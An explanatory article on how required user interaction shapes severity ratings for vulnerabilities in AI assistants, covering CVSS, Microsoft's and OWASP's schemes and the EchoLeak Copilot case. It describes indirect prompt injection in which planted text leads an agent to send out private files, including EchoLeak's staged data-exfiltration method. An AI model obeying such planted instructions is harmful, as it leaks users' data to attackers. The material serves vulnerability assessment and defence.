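# How Required User Interaction Sets the Severity of Vulnerabilities in AI Assistants

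## What is being classified, and why does user interaction matter?

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets an attacker cause harm the product ought to prevent. The vendor or a public database gives each reported vulnerability a severity rating, which customers use to decide what to repair first. The rating depends partly on user interaction, which is anything a person other than the attacker must do for the exploit to succeed. In a word processor, this is usually an easily identified act, such as opening a file, but it is harder to identify in an AI assistant because the assistant reads and acts on the user's behalf and only sometimes stops to ask.

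### Assistants, agents and hostile text

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It answers questions, summarises documents and drafts messages. An agent also takes actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in an issue brief on agent security that the term has no settled definition, but its working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue goals. Each such action is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request, for example to read a file or send a message, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. By 2026, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, coding agents were using tool calls to run commands, install packages,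 edit files and publish changes to shared repositories. Unless confined, an agent does this with the full permissions of the developer who started it.

Indirect prompt injection exploits an assistant's ability to read content and act on it, turning that ability against the user. Microsoft describes the typical sequence in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to summarise a web page. The program joins the text of the page to the user's request and passes both to the model. If an attacker has placed instructions in the page, the model may follow them as though the user had written them. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, only to something it will later read, such as an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. For coding agents, OWASP adds bug reports, project documentation, error messages and release notes. NIST,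 the US standards agency, calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the planted instructions cause an agent to take harmful actions.

The problem persists despite better programming because of how models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can eliminate the cause of that attack by making the database treat the form's contents strictly as data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It receives one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next, and nothing in the sequence enforces a difference between an instruction and the material it applies to. The article gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, which may approve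 a candidate because of a hidden line in the CV telling it to.

Developers can train a model to prioritize the proper instructions, mark outside text as untrusted, or filter suspicious content. These measures make attacks succeed less often, but none creates the missing boundary between instructions and data, and David C thinks it very possible that the problem will never be fully fixed. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks.

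Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as private data reaching the attacker or an action the user did not intend. A web page that makes an assistant write its summary in verse does not qualify, because it harms nobody. The rating therefore applies to the whole path from the hostile text to the harm, including anything people have to do along the way. Two of Microsoft's examples have the same hostile text and the same stolen data, and differ only in how the data reaches the attacker. In one, displaying the assistant's answer is enough to make the browser contact the attacker's server, so the data leaves without any action by the user. In the other, the answer contains a link, and the data leaves only if the user clicks it.

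### Dialogs, automatic approval and the sandbox

Vendors cannot count on the model to refuse, so they put controls around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all four controls that are relevant here.

In a trust dialog, the user says whether they trust the contents of a project folder. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code shows one when a user starts an interactive session in a folder not yet trusted, and normally saves the answer for that folder. Because the user answers for the whole folder before work begins, they have to judge where the files came from when they may not have looked at any of them.

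An approval dialog lets the user decide whether to allow one particular action before it happens. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code starts with read-only permission and asks before it edits a file, runs a test or executes most commands. The user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. Anthropic makes the user responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. Similarly, Microsoft's assistant in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

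Automatic approval replaces a person's decision at the moment of action with one made in advance or by software. It may be a setting that accepts all file edits, a list of permitted commands, or a classifier, a second model that reviews each proposed action and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic now turns on such a classifier by default in interactive terminal sessions. An earlier version of its *Security* documentation page listed asking the user for explicit permission as the default. One motive for the change was user fatigue. Anthropic's engineers report that users accept 93% of manual prompts, but this figure covers all kinds of requests, so it doesn't show how often users accept hostile ones.

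A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, without prompting the user and regardless of what the model requests or the user approves. A permission dialog doesn't limit a command once it is approved. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but a command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless it runs in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a related precaution in which programs inside the sandbox hold only a limited credential, and a service outside checks each exchange with the code-hosting site GitHub before attaching the real one. Sandboxes require upkeep because every new capability must be configured. In a severity rating, a sandbox mainly reduces the damage an exploit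 can do and does not increase the user interaction the exploit requires.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself, while risk is how likely the flaw is to harm a particular user or organisation, and how much harm it would do. Red Hat, a software company, defines risk as the potential for loss or damage if a threat exploits a vulnerability. Suppose two firms run the same assistant with the same flaw. One has connected it to payroll records and client correspondence, while the other uses it to polish public advertisements. The severity is the same for both, but the risk is far greater for the first.

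The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard that turns a vulnerability's properties into a score from 0 to 10, separates severity from risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from the non-profit organisation that owns the standard, limits the base score to characteristics that stay constant over time and across users' environments. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) has customers bring the score closer to risk by adding information about current threats and their own systems, which the vendor usually does not have.

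User interaction counts towards severity because the score records whether a flaw requires it, not how likely a given person is to provide it. A flaw that needs a click needs one from every user, however careful. How often a firm's staff click, which varies from person to person, is part of that firm's risk.

Needing a victim's help lowers a vulnerability's severity because the attack can fail if the victim is away, ignores the message or declines. FIRST distinguishes flaws that can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" from those that require somebody else to take part. The required act also gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong, though some acts make this easier than others. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*, an explainer from a security vendor, describes the standard's newest distinction as one between interactions a user could not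 reasonably recognise as part of an attack and those an educated user could spot.

User interaction matters just as much for how an attack spreads. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a flaw automatable when attackers can reliably automate every stage from finding targets to exploiting them. The extreme case is a worm, which passes from machine to machine by itself. An attack that needs a person to act at each machine spreads only as fast as those people act, and it stops wherever one of them refuses. Exploit buyers appear to pay more for attacks that need no interaction. *Compound decision points*, part of CERT/CC's guidance on setting priorities, places exploits that run an attacker's code remotely without user interaction among the most valuable.

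These reasons apply more strongly to some user actions than to others. Many people ask an assistant to summarise their inbox each morning, and nothing about the request looks suspicious, so an attack that requires only this is not much harder to carry out. A rating that recorded only whether the victim did anything would treat that request the same as approving a dangerous command.

### Five steps of interaction

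In a hypothetical case, a developer uses an agent that can read her mail and files and run commands. An attacker prepares a document that looks like software installation notes but contains instructions for any AI system reading it to send one of her private files to an outside address. The versions of this case compared here have the same document, agent abilities and stolen file, and differ only in what the developer must do for the attack to succeed.

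1. None. The agent processes new documents as they arrive. It reads the notes overnight and sends the file while she is asleep.
2. Ordinary use. The agent waits for a request. In the morning she asks it to summarise her new mail, as she does every day, and the file leaves while the agent prepares the summary. She has not chosen the document and may not know that it exists.
3. One click or opening a project. The agent does not reach the notes until she follows a link in the attacker's message or opens the project folder that contains them. She has turned to the attacker's material by her own act, but no dialog has asked her whether it is safe.
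4. Accepting a trust dialog. When she opens the folder, a dialog asks whether she trusts its contents. She accepts, and the agent later reads the notes and sends the file without a further question.
5. Approving the particular command. The agent has read the notes and proposes the command that would send the file. An approval dialog shows her that command, and the file leaves only if she accepts it.

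The steps are ordered by how close the victim's decision comes to the harm. A developer who asks for her morning summary decides nothing about the attacker's document. If she opens the folder, she decides to look at it; if she accepts the trust dialog, she vouches for everything in it; and if she approves the command, she decides on the harmful act itself. An exploit that needs several acts belongs at the step of the most demanding one. Severity falls from the first step to the last if all else is equal, but it seldom is. A flaw that gives an attacker control of a whole computer after a trust dialog can still outrank one that leaks a calendar entry during ordinary use.

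This five-step order is drawn from published schemes, which each make fewer distinctions, and no standards body has issued it. CVSS 4.0 has three values for user interaction, and Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* depends largely on whether harm can occur without a warning or prompt. Neither distinguishes a user who trusted a folder from one who approved the command that did the damage. The boundary between no interaction and ordinary use is also disputed, since some researchers call both "zero-click".

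A display mismatch, meaning a difference between what a dialog shows and what happens when the user accepts, is a reason to move a finding from one of the five steps to another, not a sixth step. If the developer's approval dialog showed a harmless request to list some files, but accepting it sent the private file instead, she never decided to send anything. Her click is then more like opening a folder than approving a command, and there is a case for rating the flaw that way.

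## How do scoring systems turn user interaction into a severity rating?

A rating scheme sorts user interaction into a few categories, and its designers decide how much each category affects the rating. CVSS has two categories in version 3.1 and three in version 4.0, and it combines the category that applies with other facts about the vulnerability to calculate a score. Microsoft's scheme for AI systems has two categories and doesn't calculate a score. AIVSS, a proposal from OWASP for scoring agents, starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for what the agent can do. An approval click that lowers the rating by a whole level in one scheme may barely change it in another.

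### The categories in CVSS 3.1 and 4.0

FIRST's CVSS 3.1 specification has two values for user interaction, None and Required. None means an attacker can exploit the system "without interaction from any user". Required means exploitation "requires a user to take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". FIRST's example is a flaw that can be exploited only while an administrator is installing an application. Any action counts, whether or not the user could have recognised it as dangerous.

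Version 4.0 splits Required in two, which gives three values:

- None: an attacker can exploit the system "without interaction from any human user, other than the attacker".
- Passive: exploitation needs "limited interaction by the targeted user with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload". FIRST considers such interactions involuntary, and they don't require the user to "actively subvert protections built into the vulnerable system".
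- Active: the user must "perform specific, conscious interactions with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload", or do something that "would actively subvert protection mechanisms".

CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a reference page, reproduces both sets of definitions.

FIRST illustrates the difference between Passive and Active with examples, two of which involve cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run the attacker's script in a visitor's browser. In the stored form, the script is already on the site and the victim only has to view the page, which FIRST generally counts as Passive. In the reflected form, which FIRST lists under Active, the victim's request carries the script to the site, often because the victim followed a prepared link. Accepting or dismissing a prompt or security warning before an action, such as opening a file, is also Active.

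A developer who asks an agent to summarise her mail resembles the visitor to the compromised page, so ordinary use fits Passive best. Following an attacker's link is closer to Active. Trust and approval dialogs are Active because the user accepts a prompt. Version 3.1 puts all of these acts under Required, though an analyst might not count ordinary use as an action.

In both versions, the user interaction rating depends on whether an attacker can succeed alone or "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must take part. This wording is hard to apply to agents. An agent that reads documents overnight is a process that a user once started, so an analyst could argue that interaction is necessary. But the 4.0 definition of None refers to a "human user", which supports the opposite answer.

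Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a security vendor's commentary on the preview of version 4.0, gives a practical reason for separating Active from Passive interaction. User training and timely warnings can reduce attacks that need Active interaction, such as persuading someone to enable macros in a document, but they do little against attacks that need only Passive interaction, such as an exploit that runs when the user logs in. This argument applies to an approval dialog only if the user can tell from the dialog what will happen.

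### Calculating a version 3.1 score

A version 3.1 base score has two main parts, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for the damage. User interaction enters only the part for exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

FIRST assigns a constant to each possible value. For user interaction, the constants are 0.85 for None and 0.62 for Required, so requiring interaction lowers the exploitability score by about 27%.

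Consider a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity and without an account on the system. The constants for those properties are 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85. Exploitability is then:

- None: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

Suppose the flaw causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with a constant of 0.56, and the damage stays within the vulnerable component, which FIRST calls unchanged scope. The impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³], or 5.87. Adding the two parts gives 9.76 for None and 8.71 for Required. FIRST always rounds up to one decimal place, so the published scores are 9.8 and 8.8. FIRST rates scores of 9.0 and above as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, so requiring user interaction lowers this flaw from Critical to High.

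The same formula gives the following scores for some related flaws, all with low complexity and no privileges required.

| Vulnerability | None | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, full impact | 9.8, Critical | 8.8, High |
| Local attack, full impact | 8.4, High | 7.8, High |
| Network attack, total loss of confidentiality only | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |
| Network attack, full impact, damage beyond the vulnerable component | 10.0, Critical | 9.6, Critical |

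A flaw that makes an assistant leak a user's private files without changing or deleting anything belongs in the row for confidentiality alone, where requiring one user action lowers the rating from High to Medium. If a flaw lets an attacker take control of an agent and, through it, of other systems, the last row may fit better. Interaction matters much less there. The formula gives 10.7 when no user action is required, but FIRST caps scores at 10, which removes most of the deduction for interaction, and the flaw is Critical either way.

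Because the formula multiplies its constants, requiring user interaction also lowers the score less when a flaw is already hard to exploit. If the network attack with full impact had high complexity, requiring a user would lower its score by 0.6, from 8.1 to 7.5, instead of by a full point.

Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* criticises a change in version 3 that makes analysts score attacks through malicious files, such as a PDF that exploits a document reader, as local rather than network attacks, even when the attacker is far away. The committee behind CVSS reasoned that the attacker doesn't reach the vulnerable program through the network layer, but has to trick a user into opening a file on their own machine. Version 4.0 keeps the rule, and FIRST's definition of a local attack includes one that relies on another person to open a malicious document.

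A user's action can therefore lower a version 3.1 score twice, once by changing None to Required and again by changing Network to Local. The flaw that scored 9.8 drops to 8.8 and then to 7.8. FIRST prevents a similar overlap with attack complexity by telling analysts to leave user interaction out of that metric, since it has its own. For AI assistants, the choice between Network and Local is often unclear. An assistant that runs on a vendor's servers and reads a malicious email looks like a network target. A coding agent that reads a malicious file in a downloaded project looks more like the document reader, although the attacker may be just as far away. Two analysts who agree about the user's action can still differ by a full point if one chooses Network and the other Local.

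### Scoring by groups in version 4.0

Version 4.0 scores user interaction in combination with the other metrics instead of giving it a constant of its own. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets, called MacroVectors, whose members it considered comparable in severity. Experts compared representatives of the sets, and FIRST used the comparisons to rank the sets by severity. It then set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical to stay compatible with version 3 and spread the sets over the scores in each band.

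To score a vulnerability, an analyst first finds its set. Six groups of metrics determine the set, and each group has two or three levels, with 0 the most severe. The groups cover:

1. attack vector, privileges required and user interaction
2. attack complexity and any special conditions the attack needs
3. damage to the vulnerable system
4. damage to other systems
5. whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw
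6. how much the affected customer depends on what is damaged

The network flaw from the earlier calculation has the code 000200 if it needs no user interaction. The 2 means that the flaw does no damage to other systems. If the flaw needs either Passive or Active interaction, the code becomes 100200.

Changing user interaction from None to Passive therefore moves this flaw into a less severe set, while changing it from Passive to Active keeps it in the same set. The pattern differs for other flaws because the first group combines interaction with the attacker's route and privileges. The table gives the group's level in each case.

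| Attacker's position | None | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no privileges | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network, some privileges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local, no privileges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local, some privileges | 1 | 2 | 2 |

User interaction changes the set in two of the four rows, and in both the change comes between None and Passive.

The score can still vary within a set. The most severe combination receives the set's full score from a lookup table, and the others receive slightly less. For each group, the procedure takes the gap between the set's score and that of the next less severe set, and multiplies it by how far the vulnerability is below the most severe combination in its own set. It then averages the results and subtracts the average from the set's full score. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, a program module that carries out the procedure, places None, Passive and Active at evenly spaced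 positions, but uses the spacing only to measure this distance. A move from Passive to Active is one step in one group, so the averaging reduces its effect on the score.

FIRST intends such adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' rankings. By design, then, the scores of a flaw that works when someone reads her mail and one that works only after she accepts a security warning differ by no more than the margin of error. Readers can see the distinction in the vector string, the line of abbreviated metric values that FIRST requires publishers to give with each score. It contains UI:P for Passive or UI:A for Active.

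### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* assigns a level directly, without a score. Its levels run from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical. For prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the classification is:

- Critical if the attack requires no user interaction, with "zero click" as the example
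- Important if it requires some interaction, with "one or more clicks" as the example

The same two levels apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it.

Microsoft's published table groups every kind of interaction together, as CVSS 3.1 does. A flaw that works after one click on a link and a flaw that works only after the user approves a dangerous command would both be rated Important. Ordinary use is hard to classify, because asking for a summary is an interaction but need not involve clicking on anything the attacker controls. Microsoft describes its tables as guidelines, says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reserves the right to classify anything they don't cover at its own discretion. An approval requirement could therefore lower a rating below Important in practice, although no row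 in the table provides for this.

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for Online Services* does have a lower category for web attacks that depend heavily on the victim's actions. It gives examples of cross-site scripting at each severity level. An attack that captures a user's session without any action by the victim is Critical, while one that works only if victims enter the malicious code themselves is Low. The examples also differ in how sensitive the data is, so interaction does not account for the whole drop from Critical to Low. Even so, they distinguish an unwitting victim from one who carries out the decisive step, a distinction missing from the AI table.

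When Microsoft introduced the AI scheme, its explanation, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, tied the severity of an injected instruction to who was affected. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, the case was out of scope. If other users saw it, or a product used it to make decisions about them, the severity was higher. The explanation did not mention clicks. The current table still requires harm to another user for both its Critical and Important ratings, but uses interaction to separate the two.

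Microsoft and CVSS 3.1 both rate the data leak from the earlier table one level lower when the attack needs a click. Without interaction, the leak is Critical in Microsoft's table but scores 7.5 (High) in CVSS, assuming total loss of confidentiality and unchanged scope. A reader who sees "critical" in a report about an assistant therefore needs to know which scheme the word comes from.

### OWASP's proposal for agents

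CVSS scores a flaw in a component, which critics argue is too narrow for agents. Spektion, a security vendor, says that even CVSS 4.0 does not account for the dynamic nature of AI agents and language models. OWASP's AIVSS is an attempt to fill this gap. According to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), version 0.8 was released on 19 March 2026, and Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

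The method starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP tells analysts not to use 3.1 scores, since the two versions measure impact differently. The analyst then rates the agent on ten factors, including its tools, its memory and its ability to change its own code. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The uplift, meaning the amount added for the agent's capabilities, is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

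The threat multiplier ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers are using, with a default of 0.97. The last step adds the uplift to the CVSS score and multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Human approval affects the score most directly through the autonomy factor, which measures whether the agent can commit actions "without human co-sign". An agent scores 0 if a person is always in the loop, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems.

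Suppose a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 affects an agent that acts alone and whose ten factors add up to 5. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94, and the final score is 7.9. If a person had to approve every action and nothing else changed, the factors would add up to 4 and the score would be 7.6. The effect shrinks as the CVSS score rises, so for a flaw that starts at 9.0, the same change in autonomy removes only about 0.1.

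But approval can also lower the score in two other places. The CVSS score may already be lower because CVSS classes accepting a prompt as Active user interaction. The analyst may also treat the approval dialog as a mitigation, which affects the score far more than the autonomy factor does. In the hypothetical case, classing the approval requirement as a strong mitigation would reduce the score from 7.6 to 5.1. The total before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a flaw with a strong mitigation can't score above 6.7, which is Medium, and one with a partial mitigation can't be Critical.

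The final score therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst thinks the approval dialog works. OWASP counts a mitigation as strong only if it is effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. Its default is to assume weak or no mitigation, because it finds that protections in agent systems are often incomplete or possible to bypass. A dialog that users accept out of habit is unlikely to meet the standard for a strong mitigation.

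AIVSS also moves away from severity in the strict sense, because two customers running the same flawed software can get different scores if one gives its agent more tools or freedom. OWASP accepts this. It says that if a flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS, the deployment is the main problem, and the customer should restrict the agent or add human oversight instead of relying on a patch. OWASP also advises treating scores as close as 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, and says the 0.67 mitigation factor is provisional and will be adjusted as organisations report their experience.

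### Whether needing a user predicts less harm

These schemes all rate a flaw as less serious if the attacker needs someone's help. The size of the reduction comes from expert judgement. For version 3.1, the CVSS committee assigned metric values and a severity level to each of a set of real vulnerabilities, and worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels. FIRST accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination the committee considered High could score from 6.6 to 9.3. The constants 0.85 and 0.62 were chosen to make the formula agree with the committee's ratings, so the 27% difference between them doesn't measure how much less often attacks that need a user succeed.

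The rankings behind version 4.0 also came from experts comparing severity. FIRST's descriptions of the two exercises don't mention any records of actual attacks. A fair test of the assumption would compare how often attackers exploit flaws that require user interaction with how often they exploit similar flaws that don't, adjusting for how widely people use the affected products.

The version 3.1 formula can also rank flaws in an order that a security team would not want to follow. Suppose the network flaw that scores 9.8 has no known exploit, while attackers are already exploiting the otherwise identical flaw that requires user interaction and scores 8.8. FIRST lets analysts adjust for the state of exploit code by multiplying the score by 0.91 when no exploit exists and by 1 when a reliable one is in use. The first flaw falls to 9.0 and the second stays at 8.8, so the flaw that attackers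 are exploiting still ranks lower. Because the multiplier is never above 1, evidence of exploitation can't restore the points deducted for user interaction.

FIRST distinguishes severity from risk. The base score describes a reasonable worst case and was never meant to predict exploitation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* helps customers refine that score, and FIRST also suggests that they consider factors outside CVSS, such as the number of people affected. Version 4.0 introduced labels that show which metrics a score includes. A CVSS-B score uses only the base metrics, while a CVSS-BTE score adds threat and environmental metrics. According to FIRST, a score is more useful for setting priorities when more metrics go into it.

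This is a good defence of the standard, but not of the way many people would naturally use a published score. The US National Vulnerability Database and product vendors typically provide only the base score. A customer who fixes flaws in order of base score treats severity as a forecast of attacks, and will tend to leave flaws that require user interaction until later, whether or not attackers do.

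Version 4.0 also records whether attackers can automate an exploit across many targets, but this metric is supplemental and doesn't affect the score. For example, an attacker could send thousands of inboxes an injection that works only when a user asks for a summary. The Passive value for user interaction would lower its score, and only the supplemental metric would show that the attack can be automated across many targets.

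Customers can change the interaction value to fit their own systems. Both versions include an environmental metric, Modified User Interaction, that replaces the published value, and FIRST allows changes that raise or lower the score. If an advisory assumes an approval step but an organisation's agents run without one, the organisation could change Required or Active to None and recalculate. For the network flaw with full impact in version 3.1, that would raise the score from 8.8 back to 9.8.

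## What counts as zero-click in an AI assistant?

CVSS has no value called zero-click. Security researchers took the word from attacks on mobile phones, in which an incoming message can compromise a phone even if its owner never opens it. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Adir Gruss, the firm's cofounder, told Fortune (2025) that his team had found "the equivalent of the 'zero click' for mobile phones, but for AI agents".

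The comparison is inexact. A phone processes messages as they arrive, while most assistants wait for a question. Between the arrival of the hostile text and the harm, the victim has often done something, even if it was only to ask about this week's meetings. Researchers and vendors apply the label to three situations:

1. Unattended processing: the system handles incoming content by itself. An agent sorts mail as it arrives, reads the hostile message and acts on it while nobody is at the keyboard.
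2. Retrieval: the victim asks an ordinary question and the assistant finds the hostile content. She asks about the expenses policy, and the assistant searches her files and mailbox and picks up the attacker's email along the way.
3. Pointing: the victim directs the assistant to the hostile content without knowing what it holds. She asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains instructions for the assistant.

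Only unattended processing matches the zero-click attacks on phones, because the victim does nothing. When the assistant retrieves content, the victim has chosen to use the assistant but does not choose what it reads. When she points the assistant at a page, she also chooses the page.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material. It searches the user's mailbox, cloud storage, internal sites and chat history for relevant content, then passes what it finds to the language model along with the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can email an employee and so put text where Copilot will search.

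*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, describes an attack that begins with one email. The email stays in the mailbox until the victim asks Copilot a question that makes the email seem relevant. Copilot then retrieves it along with genuine material, and the model follows its text as instructions. The model picks out sensitive information from its context and puts it in the answer in a form that makes the victim's browser send it to the attacker when the answer appears. The leak could include the chat history and any document Copilot had fetched. Aim also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the victim might have seen nothing odd.

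Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers.

The researchers reached the final version of the attack in stages, each removing something the user had to do. At first, the data left only if the user clicked a link in Copilot's answer. They then replaced the link with content that the browser loaded automatically, but this worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to a site the attacker controlled. The final version needed neither the click nor the invitation. In all three versions, the user still had to ask Copilot something before the email could do any harm. The term "zero-click" therefore describes how the data got out more accurately than how the hostile text got in.

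Ravia claims that the attack worked "without relying on specific user behavior", which allows for some user behaviour. The victim had to ask a question, but in Aim's test Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia contrasts EchoLeak with earlier attacks in which the user "explicitly refers a chatbot to a malicious resource". Aim therefore counted an attack as zero-click if the assistant retrieved the malicious content while answering a question, but not if the user had to direct the assistant to it.

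Other writers dropped the qualification. The Next Web reported that EchoLeak needed "no user interaction at all" and that Copilot processed the hostile documents automatically, which describes unattended processing. Reddy and Gujral's paper *EchoLeak* also calls the flaw zero-click and emphasises that a single email was enough. But according to Aim, an employee would have lost data only after asking Copilot something.

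### The score of 9.3

Microsoft rated EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's description of it as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network".

One version 3.1 vector that produces this score is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N. It describes a low-complexity network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction and does damage beyond the vulnerable component. The attack has a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and no impact on availability. If Microsoft used this vector to give EchoLeak its 9.3, it did not count the victim's question as user interaction.

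Changing only user interaction from None to Required lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2 and the severity from Critical to High, even though the flaw, the email and the stolen data are the same. FIRST's formula adds the impact part of the score, 4.72, to the exploitability part, 3.89. It then multiplies the sum by 1.08, because the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, and rounds up to 9.3. Requiring user interaction reduces exploitability to 2.84, which gives 8.2.

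The score alone doesn't prove how Microsoft treated interaction. A flaw that requires user interaction also scores 9.3 if the loss of integrity is high instead of low. Those values would fit EchoLeak less well, since Microsoft describes a disclosure of information, not a serious alteration of it. Microsoft's severity table for AI systems rates prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical only if it requires no interaction. If Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical on that basis, it didn't count asking Copilot a question as interaction.

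Official scorers can disagree about whether a flaw requires user interaction even when the victim has to click. SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on one click. Microsoft scored it 6.5 because it required interaction, while the US National Vulnerability Database assessed it as requiring none and scored it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. There is more room for disagreement when the interaction is a question the victim would have asked anyway.

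### Whether ordinary use is interaction

An analyst could score ordinary use as None because the victim did not choose the email, may not know it exists, and asked Copilot something she would have asked anyway. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the exploitation. Requiring user interaction usually lowers a score because the victim may not cooperate, but that reason hardly applies to an employee who asks Copilot questions all day, since the attacker only has to send the email and wait.

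A score of None is also more consistent with how analysts treat other products. Every exploit depends on somebody having used the product, if only to install the server or switch on the phone. Analysts don't count these acts, and if they did, no flaw would ever score None. Asking an assistant questions could be treated the same way, since it is the normal use of the product and the reason people bought it.

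The argument for Passive is that FIRST's wording covers the participation of a "user-initiated process" as well as that of a user, and EchoLeak depends on such a process, Copilot's search of the mailbox. If the victim goes on leave for two weeks, the email does nothing during that time. The attacker can't choose when the theft happens, and someone may delete the email or Microsoft may fix the flaw first.

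FIRST's treatment of stored cross-site scripting supports this reading. FIRST generally scores the flaw as Passive rather than None, even though the visitor to a compromised page, like the Copilot user, neither chose the attack nor could reasonably avoid it.

Passive interaction means interaction with "the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload", and the visitor opens the page that holds the script. The Copilot user asks about expenses and never opens the email, so her case could be seen as different. In EchoLeak, however, she receives an answer built from the email, and the data leaves when her browser displays it. This makes her position closer to the visitor's than that difference suggests, though the resemblance would weaken if the data left from the vendor's servers before she saw anything.

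Under one reading, an attack is zero-click if it works even when the victim does nothing, and under the other, if she could not have stopped it by being careful. EchoLeak is zero-click only in the second sense. Researchers who call it zero-click have that sense in mind, and they are right that training employees to be suspicious of links would not have helped. CVSS user interaction concerns whether the victim has to do anything, so Passive is the better value for retrieval under version 4.0.

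Neither value in version 3.1 fits well when an attack depends on the user asking the assistant a routine question. None implies that the attacker needs nothing from the user, while Required puts the question in the same category as approving a dangerous command. An analyst who picks None for an attack like EchoLeak may consider it the smaller error. Version 4.0 adds a middle value, Passive, but deciding whether ordinary use counts as interaction is still just as important. For a network attack that needs no privileges, that decision affects the score more than whether the user also accepted a security warning.

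The answer can also depend on the deployment. Retrieval that happens only when a user asks a question at one firm becomes unattended processing at another firm that schedules the same question to run every morning.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, calls an attack zero-click even if a person has to start the agent. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) describes what the team learned from twelve months of tests on deployed agents. Several tests produced what the team calls zero-click chains, in which an outside input led to serious harm "with no human interaction beyond the initial agent invocation". The harm included data theft and lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised system to reach others.

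How much this leaves out depends on the product. If someone started an agent a month ago and left it to process invoices, that action is so remote from the attack that the case amounts to unattended processing. With a chatbot, each new question could count as an invocation, and EchoLeak would qualify. Read literally, the team's wording would also cover an attack in which the user starts an agent by telling it to summarise a hostile page, because it places no limit on what the user asks for at the start.

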